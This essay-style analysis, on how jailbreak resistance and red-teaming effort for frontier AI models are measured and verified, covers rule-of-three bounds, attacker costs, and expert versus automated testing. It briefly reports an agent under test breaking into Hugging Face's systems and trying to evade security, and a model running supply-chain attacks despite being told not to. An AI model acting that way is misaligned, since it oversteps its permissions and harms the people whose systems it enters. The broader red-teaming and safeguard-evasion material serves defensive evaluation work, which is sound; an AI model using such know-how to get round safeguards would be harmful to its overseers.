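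Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concluded that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 work on the limits of what testing can establish for software that needs ultra-high dependability. It adds that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that it can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

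*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes this calculation for self-driving cars. The American traffic death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would, by the rule of three, have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. The paper concludes that showing reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take millions of miles, if not billions, and that the industry needs other ways to test.

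Crashes are much more common than deaths, so estimating their rate takes less driving. In a mailing-list discussion of these figures, Peter Bishop suggested that a million miles would be enough for crashes, a distance 100 cars could cover in a year. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the cars must also meet "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers, which a million miles on a sunny motorway would not provide.

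Software companies can test much faster than attackers can attack, an advantage car makers lack. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing could show that it meets the aviation standard. OpenAI would need three billion attempts without a success to show that fewer than one short attack in a billion succeeds. On the earlier assumptions, that is more than 50 million A100-equivalent hours, about 76 times the GPT-5.6 figure. A company with 100,000 chips could do this, though at great expense, but it would be much harder to make the three billion attempts resemble what real attackers will do.

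### Learning from near misses

The rule of three uses only the fact that each attempt failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) also measures how close each failed attempt came to succeeding. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so a prompt that it refuses 99 times may get a harmful answer on the hundredth. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. As the number of prompts grows, the highest elicitation probability among them rises along a fairly predictable curve.

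Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, to about −2.7 for 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then have a 1.7 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer, even though ordinary testing of the first 1,000 would almost certainly have found nothing.

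The researchers take the ten highest probabilities in the test set, convert each probability *P* to a score of −ln(−ln *P*), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. They then extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst prompt in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, while a simpler statistical model was too low in 72 per cent. But the average error was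 a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. A smaller test used real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three times out of four, the method correctly predicted when some prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether a cheap or an expensive attacker model would find the worse prompt on the same budget. They chose correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the model that won more often. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, they were right 79 per cent of the time. A company could use these forecasts to plan a search, but the gain is modest.

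The method accounts for real use being up to a thousand times larger than the test, but not for attackers who behave differently from the testers. The researchers assumed that later prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers wouldn't adapt to the model's answers.

### Curves of success against attacker budget

OpenAI does test against attackers who adapt. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, the attacker converses with the model and changes its approach based on the replies. OpenAI then plots the model's success rate against the number of attempts the attacker can make. For *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

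If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the curve would follow (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and its first point would determine the rest. Real curves can differ because some scenarios are easier to defend than others. Suppose the model never fails in half of the test scenarios and fails on 10 per cent of attempts in the other half. The average failure rate is 5 per cent, so the formula predicts a 36 per cent success rate for the defender after 20 attempts. The true figure is 56 per cent, because half of the scenarios never fail however often the attacker tries. A reader therefore learns more from the whole curve than from an average failure rate.

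Grading mistakes also matter more at high budgets. If a grader wrongly reports a jailbreak once in 1,000 attempts, a model that is never jailbroken would appear to fail in 63 per cent of searches with a budget of 1,000 attempts. When OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 curve, it warned that results vary more at high budgets and called those results "directional rather than definitive".

Astra did better on this test than earlier models. The attackers in the test were also quite different from the ones OpenAI had used in training, which makes the improvement more believable. The curves are useful for ranking models, but they haven't been shown to predict anyone's chance of breaking the product. OpenAI ran the test without the production safeguards, and it reports no comparison between the curves and the success of real attackers.

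### Simulating ordinary use

OpenAI has gone further in validating a different kind of forecast, one that concerns ordinary users. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. A grader labels the replacements, and the share that break a rule becomes the forecast of how often the new model will break it after release. Because the conversations are real, they contain few clues that the model is being tested.

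For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies, and disallowed replies on mental health to fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. It used a fairly loose statistical test and didn't correct for checking many categories, so one of these changes could be due to chance.

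*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares such forecasts with what happened after release. For six of nine categories of disallowed content, the simulation was closer to the real rate than tests with deliberately difficult prompts. When the real rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer than the difficult prompts in all four categories and closer than a guess of no change in 8 of 11. For smaller changes, it was closer in only two of five comparisons with the difficult prompts and three of nine with the guess. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92 per cent of the time.

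The evidence for GPT-5.6 itself is weaker. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2-fold, but it got this figure by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and comparing the result with rates it already knew. This tests whether the simulation works, but not how well it forecasts a new model. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it then changed the method too much to check them fairly.

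Even a perfect simulation of ordinary use would provide little information about a jailbreak search. The simulation draws on past ChatGPT conversations. Determined attackers are presumably rare in those conversations, and the people who will attack the new model may not have started yet.

### What a large search does to an attacker's costs

A large search is worth running even though it can't prove that no jailbreak remains. It finds the easiest jailbreaks, and once the company fixes them, an attacker has to look for rarer ones. If each attempt takes *c* compute-hours and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker needs *c*/*p* compute-hours on average to get the first success, so making jailbreaks ten times rarer means the attacker needs ten times as much compute.

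If a short attempt costs 1.5 cents, as estimated earlier, a jailbreak costs about $5 on average at a success rate of 0.3 per cent. At a success rate of one in 13 million, it costs about $195,000, and the attacker has to send millions of suspicious messages without losing the account. Many people who would spend $5 on a jailbreak would give up long before reaching that total.

There is some evidence that developers have increased the effort needed to break their safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk summarised by FAR.AI, Davies said that his team had broken the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, but that doing so had become much harder. A company could fail every such test and still have made attacks impractical for most attackers.

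FAR.AI reports its results as a cost per jailbreak. It divided its spending on each model by the number of jailbreaks the random search found, which gives about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the figure for Grok in cybersecurity at only $24. A second method accounts for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. By that method, cybersecurity is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken, at $206. The ranking of the models stays the same, but the dollar amounts depend heavily on the method.

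FAR.AI uses the rule of three to report a cost of more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives the same figure for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the random search found nothing there either. The figure therefore depends on how much FAR.AI searched, and a longer search that also found nothing would have raised it without any change to the models.

The formula Timm and colleagues use for the floor calculates an average, so they overstate the result when they interpret it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95 per cent confidence. At the success rate used to calculate the floor, an attacker who spent a tenth of the money would still have about a 10 per cent chance of success. The figure also applies only to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools and picks templates at random. An attacker with a better idea may pay much less, and one who copies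 a published jailbreak pays almost nothing.

### From a success rate to a risk

Suppose a company did know its jailbreak rate exactly. It would still need several other numbers to estimate the risk:

expected harm = number of attackers × chance that each gets a jailbreak × chance that the rest of the plan works × harm if it does

The number of attackers matters because a group can succeed even when each member would probably fail alone. If each attempt has a 0.3 per cent chance of success, a person who makes ten attempts has a 3 per cent chance of succeeding. If 100 people make ten attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95 per cent, and anyone who succeeds can share the jailbreak with the others.

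Attackers can also choose among companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that overall security depends largely on the least protected capable model that attackers can access. If Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, an attacker can try Grok 4.5. Stronger safeguards at one company therefore reduce harm from its own model more than they reduce total harm.

Some failures are far more harmful than others. At a billion replies a day, OpenAI's forecast for harassment would mean 86,000 violations daily, which may be tolerable for rude messages but would be catastrophic if each violation were a usable recipe for a biological weapon. FAR.AI checked that the answers it obtained were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, so its counts can't be turned into expected casualties.

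The rest of the plan may also fail. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards put obstacles along the whole chain. When FAR.AI sent its requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's system rejected every one before the model wrote anything. OpenAI's system rejected at least 80 per cent at that stage in biology and cybersecurity, but no more than 20 per cent in the other domains, where it relied mainly on the model's own refusals.

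The failure rates of separate layers can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. If two filters each miss 5 per cent of attacks and fail independently, together they miss 0.25 per cent. If the second filter instead misses half of whatever gets past the first, the combined rate is 2.5 per cent, ten times as high. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to aircraft systems that run several separately written programs as a precaution. Engineers had assumed that the programs would fail independently, but no feasible experiment could confirm this at the reliability they needed. AI safeguards are even more likely to fail together, since a disguise that hides a request from one classifier may well hide it from the next. The company therefore has to measure how often the second layer stops attacks that have already got past the first.

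## Comparing machine hours with expert hours

GPT-5.6 allows a rough comparison because both automated tools and human experts searched it for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's automated search used over 700,000 A100e GPU-hours. The UK AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks with tools, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. They also did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

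The institute almost certainly didn't succeed by making more attempts. In Anthropic's 2025 public jailbreaking challenge, participants averaged about 81 chats an hour. At that pace, a tester would make fewer than 500 attempts in six hours. On the earlier assumptions, OpenAI's search could have made 39 million short attempts, which would take one person about 480,000 hours at the same pace.

### Dates, versions and people

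OpenAI's automated search had reached 700,000 hours by June 26, 2026, but OpenAI gives no dates for the institute's rounds, and some may have come before or during the search. OpenAI also improved the system along the way in response to the institute's findings. It would therefore be too strong to say that experts broke a system that had already survived 700,000 hours of attack. Even after OpenAI had mitigated the jailbreaks the institute had reported, the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. I would give that expectation a lot of weight, because its testers had found a way in every time so far.

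The automated search also found universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI published CyberGym results for the best of them. OpenAI gives no comparable score for the institute's jailbreaks, so readers can't tell how much better those were or whether the automated search had already found some of them.

"Within hours" is also vague, because it could mean elapsed time or working time. If five people worked for six hours, they did 30 hours of work, but OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part or whether they used automated tools. The hours also don't include the time the testers had already spent learning. Davies, who works at the institute, said in his talk on jailbreaks that his team had spent two years attacking safeguards with most of the leading developers.

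OpenAI reports the institute's universal jailbreaks only for cybersecurity and doesn't say whether the institute also tried biology. It gives one biology result, which it calls early, from other red-teamers who attempted six new tasks based on novel threat scenarios. The safeguards caught 93.5 per cent of the key prompts.

The four private firms that OpenAI hired had more than a month with GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, so they evidently found something. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks they reported or how many were universal. A jailbreak had to produce forbidden output on several examples to pass the first screening. OpenAI then tested the promising ones on longer benchmarks such as CyberGym.

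### The effect of grey-box access

The institute's testers had an advantage over real attackers because they had grey-box access, meaning they could see some of the system's internals. They could read the reasoning of the safety reasoner and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and they saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. The private firms also saw the reasoning and the labels.

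Suppose an attack has to get past three layers of protection, and for each layer exactly one of ten variations works. Testers who can see which layer stopped them can solve the layers one at a time, in at most 30 tries, while testers who learn only that the attack failed may have to try all 1,000 combinations. Real safeguards are more complicated, and OpenAI reports no trial in which the same people attacked with and without the extra information, so its results don't show how much grey-box access shortened the institute's work.

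The institute's hours are therefore a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need. But a jailbreak is only an input, so once someone has found it, other people can use it without seeing any internals until the company blocks it. Grey-box access also lets a company find and fix more faults for the same money. To estimate an outsider's effort, a company would need a separate test through an ordinary account.

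### Six hours on GPT-5.5

The institute had also broken the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, the previous model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the testers were expert red-teamers and that the jailbreak also worked over several turns when the model acted as an agent.

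OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final configuration worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version than the one released to the public. The released version may have been much stronger, or OpenAI may have blocked that jailbreak and left similar ones open. The GPT-5.6 results are more informative on this point because the institute tested again after OpenAI made changes and found more jailbreaks.

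### Anthropic's human tests

Anthropic has published the hours people spent on three rounds of testing its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models and block dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the hours for the first two rounds, and Anthropic's 2026 post introducing the next generation of classifiers gives them for the third.

| Test | People counted | Estimated hours | Hours per person | Result |
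|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | 183 | Over 3,000 | About 16 | No universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 | About 11 | One universal jailbreak |
| Next-generation classifiers | Not given | Over 1,700 | Unknown | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |

To test the prototype, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Nobody found one in two months.

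But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. A system that refused everything would withstand any number of hours of testing, so the 3,000 hours mean little unless we also know how often the prototype refused harmless questions. Anthropic then built a version that refused only 0.38 per cent more harmless requests than Claude did without classifiers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 3,000 hours were spent testing the prototype, so they are not evidence about this more practical version.

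In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and challenged participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. This seems to have been the revised system, although Anthropic doesn't say so outright. The safeguards held for the first five days, so Anthropic could have reported a clean result if the challenge had ended then. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

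It's tempting to conclude that the revised system was weaker than the prototype, but one success is too few to show this. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in *t* hours is then

e^(−*t*/3,700)

By this calculation, the prototype would have had about a 44 per cent chance of getting through its 3,000 hours of testing unbroken even if the two systems had been equally strong.

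The same calculation applies to the next-generation classifiers, which were tested for 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak being found. At a rate of one per 3,700 hours, a test of that length would find none about 63 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Anthropic has better evidence from a direct comparison, in which replacing separate classifiers for the user's messages and Claude's answers with one that reads both together cut successful jailbreaks by human red-teamers by more than half.

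Anthropic also counted 198,000 attempts in the 1,700 hours, or about one every 31 seconds. At that speed, an attempt was probably a single message rather than a developed attack, unless the testers used scripts. Anthropic divides its one high-risk vulnerability by the number of queries to get a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries. That rate would halve if the testers sent twice as many messages and learned nothing new.

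Totals of human hours also depend on whose time is counted. The 3,700 hours cover only people who got past at least one question, because Anthropic wanted to know how the system performed against experienced jailbreakers. The 13,960 people who tried the challenge spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more in total, and those Anthropic left out spent about half an hour each. Anthropic could have published the larger total, nearly three times as high, for the same week of testing and the same single universal jailbreak.

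### Universal jailbreaks and lesser failures

During that week, 339 people jailbroke Claude if one detailed answer to a forbidden question is enough to count, but only one jailbreak succeeded if the same method has to work on all eight questions without major changes. The borderline jailbreak needed substantial changes for some questions.

A jailbreak may also damage the model's abilities. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks reduced accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to as low as 32 per cent. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may receive bad advice. By contrast, the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search barely reduced GPT-5.6's ability.

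These differences matter when a jailbreak appears soon after a launch, as one did for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A single forbidden answer wouldn't contradict a company's claim that its testers had found no universal jailbreak, but a reusable method that worked across a whole domain would show that they had missed something, if it also worked on the version they tested.

### What makes an expert hour productive

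Total hours don't show how much testers differ in skill. Only about 2.4 per cent of the people who tried Anthropic's challenge got past at least one question, and four got past all eight. Skill made a similarly large difference in FAR.AI's tests, where an experienced red-teamer's choices far outperformed random ones on two of the models. A company could double its hours by recruiting more beginners and learn almost nothing, but adding one strong tester might change the result.

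Testers also need time to understand the system and freedom to change their approach. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's counterpart to the UK institute. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and learned how it was built before attacking the released version. Its team found two security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, which worked about half the time.

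A search that only rewrote prompts would have missed this attack, because part of it depended on conventional software flaws. Someone reviewing CAISI's timesheets halfway through might have judged the work so far fruitless, although the later success depended on it.

Prize money may also help. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day of its challenge, and the first complete successes came on the sixth. The prizes may have attracted better jailbreakers or persuaded people to keep going, but participants had also had more time to learn the system. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four successful participants, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours. Partly because most participants received nothing, the total is less than a tenth of the lower rental estimate for OpenAI's automated search, though it excludes the cost of Anthropic's staff and computing.

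An automated grader gave the participants an advantage over ordinary attackers by quickly showing whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged for the whole week. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and update the classifiers when it found a weakness.

Machines are more productive than people at some kinds of testing. GPT-Red, for example, far outperformed human red-teamers on prompt injection. Automated attackers probably do best when software can score each attempt quickly and the type of attack is chosen in advance. They can also replay every known jailbreak after each fix, which would be slow and tedious for people. The number of GPU-hours equivalent to an expert hour therefore depends on the kind of testing.

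### Time to jailbreak

The time experts need to find a jailbreak measures how well a system resists attack. Testing hours measure effort, so a company can raise them by running more machines without making the system harder to break.

Davies reported that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months, about a 42-fold increase. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, so a single figure for a whole model could be badly misleading. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

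Davies credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards rather than to more intelligent models. Across the models, differences in capability scores accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (*R*² = 0.097). A customer therefore can't assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to misuse.

The trend may understate how much the defences have improved, because the attackers have improved too. An attack that takes a practised team seven hours might have taken that team much longer when it was new to the work. A change in the testers' access could also lengthen or shorten the time, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

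The time one team takes to break a system is also a noisy measurement. Suppose a system takes seven hours to break on average, and testers are equally likely to succeed in each hour they are still trying. They would succeed within the first hour about 13 per cent of the time, and would still be trying after 14 hours about as often. Several teams working separately would give a much better estimate than one team's best result.

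The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 results are hard to place on this trend. The six hours for GPT-5.5 are close to the seven in the talk, but the domain and the testers' access may have differed. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says only that the institute "often" needed hours. If OpenAI had published the time for each round, readers could see whether its fixes made the next jailbreak harder to find.

### The clean result for Astra

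Four private firms tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards and, by contrast, OpenAI says that none of them found a jailbreak that met its criteria. This is encouraging, especially as OpenAI uses firms that already know its policies and safeguards. But without knowing how many hours the firms spent, a reader can't tell how hard they tried.

How much the finding rules out depends on the hours worked, and OpenAI's description fits both 64 hours and 640. If each firm assigned one person for two eight-hour days, the total would be 64 hours, and by the rule of three, the finding would rule out a rate above about one jailbreak per 21 hours at 95 per cent confidence. If each firm assigned two people for two 40-hour weeks, the total would be 640 hours and the limit about one per 213 hours.

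Even 64 hours without a jailbreak would suggest an improvement if the testers were as good as the institute's and had the same access. At an average of one jailbreak per six hours, as in the single result for GPT-5.5, they would have only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of finding none. But the firms may have been less skilled, and may have seen less of the system. OpenAI says that Astra's testers received feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards. It doesn't mention access to the safety reasoner's reasoning, which the firms testing GPT-5.6 could read.

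OpenAI also describes the criteria differently. For Astra, a jailbreak had to get the model to do things the policies forbid, and OpenAI then measured how much of its ability the model retained. In cybersecurity, OpenAI screened jailbreaks on part of ExploitBench before running the full benchmark. A method that produced several forbidden answers but no working exploit might have passed the first screening for GPT-5.6 and failed to qualify for Astra. The firms could therefore have found lesser failures and still have found "no qualifying jailbreak."

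OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks for Astra, perhaps because they had access to more of the system's internals than the firms did. Or the jailbreaks may not have met the criteria OpenAI applied to the firms. Either way, Astra is a counterexample to the general rule that outside experts find what automated searches miss.

SecureBio's outside test of Astra's biological safeguards instead used a fixed set of requests. The protected system refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six still got through, although SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that such answers vary in risk. The system also allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent.

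A government test of Astra's safeguards, like those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, would help settle how strong they are. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card includes a section on the UK institute's tests of the cyber safeguards, and the GPT-5.6 card has a similar one. The Astra card lists the institute's work under alignment and monitorability instead. The institute may have tested Astra's safeguards without OpenAI publishing the results.

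The institute's later published tests don't fill the gap. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the institute switched off the cyber classifiers for its September 2026 study of Astra's attacks on simulated software projects. The institute noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but the study didn't test whether they do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a later test in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The OpenAI models in that test also lacked the cyber guardrails of the public versions.

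SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its production safeguards on, but only for biology. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the protected versions refused every request on a benchmark about evading screening, while an early version with the biological classifiers off rarely refused. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings four days after receiving access. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. All these versions used the same underlying model checkpoint, but an hour of testing on one could give the opposite result from an hour on another.

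## Checking the claim from outside the company

Nobody outside the company can confirm how many hours a developer spent attacking a model before releasing it. Outsiders can still catch some false claims with arithmetic, saved copies of system cards and tests of the product, since anyone with an account can attack a released model.

### Why outsiders can't confirm the hours

The direct evidence is in the company's computing cluster records, which are private. Even legislators have to ask for such logs. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent under test got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The office of US Representative Casar asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the incident. Its questions included when the agent had begun the test and when it had first tried to get past OpenAI's security measures.

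An outsider can't tell from the finished model how much testing the company did, because testing a model doesn't change its parameters. If a company used 700,000 compute-hours to search for jailbreaks and fixed nothing, the model would be identical to one it had never tested. If the company did fix what it found, the system might be harder to break, but better training data or a better classifier could have the same effect with far less testing. Outsiders can estimate the compute used to train a downloadable model from its size and the amount of training data, if the developer discloses that amount, but they have no comparable way to estimate the compute used to test it.

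The company also chooses the unit. Depending on the conversion, 700,000 A100e hours could mean from 110,000 to 426,000 hours on H100 chips. Even an outsider who learned the true number of H100-hours might be unable to show that the published figure was wrong.

Companies can also leave out work that went badly. Suppose a week-long search has an even chance of finding no jailbreak, and the company runs five such searches independently. It has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one clean week to report. A report on only that week could be accurate while omitting any searches that found jailbreaks.

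Outside evaluators with early access are only somewhat better placed to check the claim. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators get limited, often unverifiable information about models and have days rather than weeks to test them. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The version evaluators test may also differ from the one on sale. The institute's question about GPT-5.5's final configuration, for example, went unanswered.

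The Future of Life Institute based its grades on public material and a survey, which four of the nine companies didn't return. Readers can use these grades to compare what companies disclose, but not to confirm an hours figure that appears only in a company's own documents.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Companies have good reasons to keep much of their testing private. A log of successful jailbreaks would show attackers how to carry them out. Charnock and colleagues add that close access to safety classifiers could reveal ways around them, and that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Arranging secure access also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can probably manage these problems with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and secure document rooms.

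None of these reasons applies to the total number of hours alone. An attacker can't use the total to work out where to look, and a company that has published it has already done the work of calculating it. The same is true of the campaign's dates, the definition of an A100e hour and whether the company metered the hours or estimated them. A breakdown by risk domain is harder to judge, because attackers could use it to find the area the company had searched least.

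Trade secrets become relevant when a company adds the details that readers need to turn hours into attempts. The earlier formula for tokens can be rearranged:

active parameters = total operations / (2 × tokens)

If OpenAI published its hours, chips, utilisation and token count, a competitor could estimate the size of the target model. In the earlier example, 7.9 × 10²² operations and 390 billion tokens give about 100 billion active parameters. Without the utilisation figure, the competitor could calculate only an upper limit of about a trillion parameters. A company could therefore withhold its utilisation and still publish its token count, which is more useful to readers than the hours.

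### Comparing the figure with known capacity

The simplest check is whether the company had enough chips to do the work in the time available. OpenAI reportedly spent "multiple weeks" finding weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and hardening it. If the search lasted only two weeks, or 336 hours, it would have needed about 2,100 A100s running continuously, or about 660 H100s if the chips are compared by 16-bit arithmetic speed. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, so the claim easily passes this check.

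The check tests only whether the company could have done the work, so it is very weak for a company of that size. A hundred thousand A100s could supply 33.6 million hours in two weeks, so OpenAI could have exaggerated its figure almost 50-fold without claiming anything physically impossible.

The same arithmetic is more useful for a small developer. Suppose a start-up with 200 H100s claims 700,000 A100e hours in two weeks. Its chips could supply at most 67,200 H100-hours, which is about 213,000 A100e hours by 16-bit arithmetic speed. Even the generous FP8 conversion gives only 426,000. The claim would be false unless the start-up could explain the difference, perhaps by showing that it had rented more chips or started earlier.

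### Comparing successive cards

A reader can also check whether a company's account stays consistent across documents. In the GPT-5.6 preview card, OpenAI wrote that its safeguard testing "has already been more intensive than for any earlier release" and would continue during the preview. In the July card, OpenAI put the comparison in the past tense and said testing was continuing during deployment. OpenAI had therefore revised the passage but left the figure of "over 700,000" unchanged.

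Comparing the two cards is a consistency check, but their agreement is weak evidence for the claim because the company may have copied the sentence from one to the other.

A company would fail a consistency check if it gave two incompatible totals for the same campaign, counted in the same way. OpenAI's different totals for GPT-5.6 and Astra are not a failure, because the company counted different things. An unexplained change to an old card would also be a failure, and more worrying than a dated correction. Outsiders can detect such a change only if someone saved the earlier version, so anyone who relies on an effort figure should keep a copy of the card.

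Some discrepancies come from faults in the test. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI traced a score of 0.868 for hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Without that explanation, a reader comparing cards could have taken the score as a sign of a weakness in the model.

### Checking for results alongside the hours

A card that reports compute-hours of testing should also report what the testing found. Hours reported with findings are harder to fake than hours alone, because the company would have to invent the findings too, and those might conflict with what outside testers see.

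OpenAI published some of the evidence outsiders need to check its claim about GPT-5.6. It reported CyberGym results for its best jailbreak before and after the fixes, which are evidence that the search could find real faults. But OpenAI didn't say how many jailbreaks it found, and a company can choose its most flattering fix as the example. Outsiders can't repeat the CyberGym test without the jailbreak, which OpenAI has good reason to keep secret.

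If a company publishes only its compute-hours of safety testing, the figure may be accurate, but readers can't tell whether the testing found nothing or found many problems that the company didn't report.

### Testing the released product

Outsiders can test how well a model resists jailbreaks much more directly than they can test how much testing went into it. FAR.AI's random search of 1,000 templates found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, which fits OpenAI's claim that its safeguards are strong. The result doesn't confirm the 700,000 hours, since another company might have reached the same resistance with a tenth of the testing.

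A test that breaks the safeguards is also hard to interpret. One universal jailbreak doesn't contradict OpenAI's claims, because the company aims only to make them hard to find. If an ordinary user quickly found one without inside information or a published method to copy, that would be much stronger evidence against the claims. Even then, the tester would need to record the date and model version, because the company may have changed the safeguards since its own tests.

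Public testing also has practical limits. Charnock and colleagues point out that caps on how fast users can send requests may prevent testers from collecting enough data for a statistically significant result. A commercial product's protections can also hide what the underlying model can do. When the company replaces a model, nobody can repeat an old test unless the company keeps the earlier version available.

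Terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing a product's safeguards, so an independent tester may break a contract. Account bans also limit the number of attempts. By the rule of three, a tester needs 3,000 attempts without a success to show that the success rate is below 0.1 per cent. If the company bans each account after 50 suspicious messages, the test requires 60 accounts, and opening new ones after a ban may break the terms again.

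A ban is also evidence that one of the company's safeguards works. If the company exempts approved researchers from bans, they can collect more data, but they no longer test the protection that an ordinary attacker would face. A public claim that a product resisted 3,000 attempts is therefore incomplete unless the tester says whether the company had agreed not to ban the accounts used.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent

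The best-documented dispute over a company's safety effort is about OpenAI's promise of computing power for research. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

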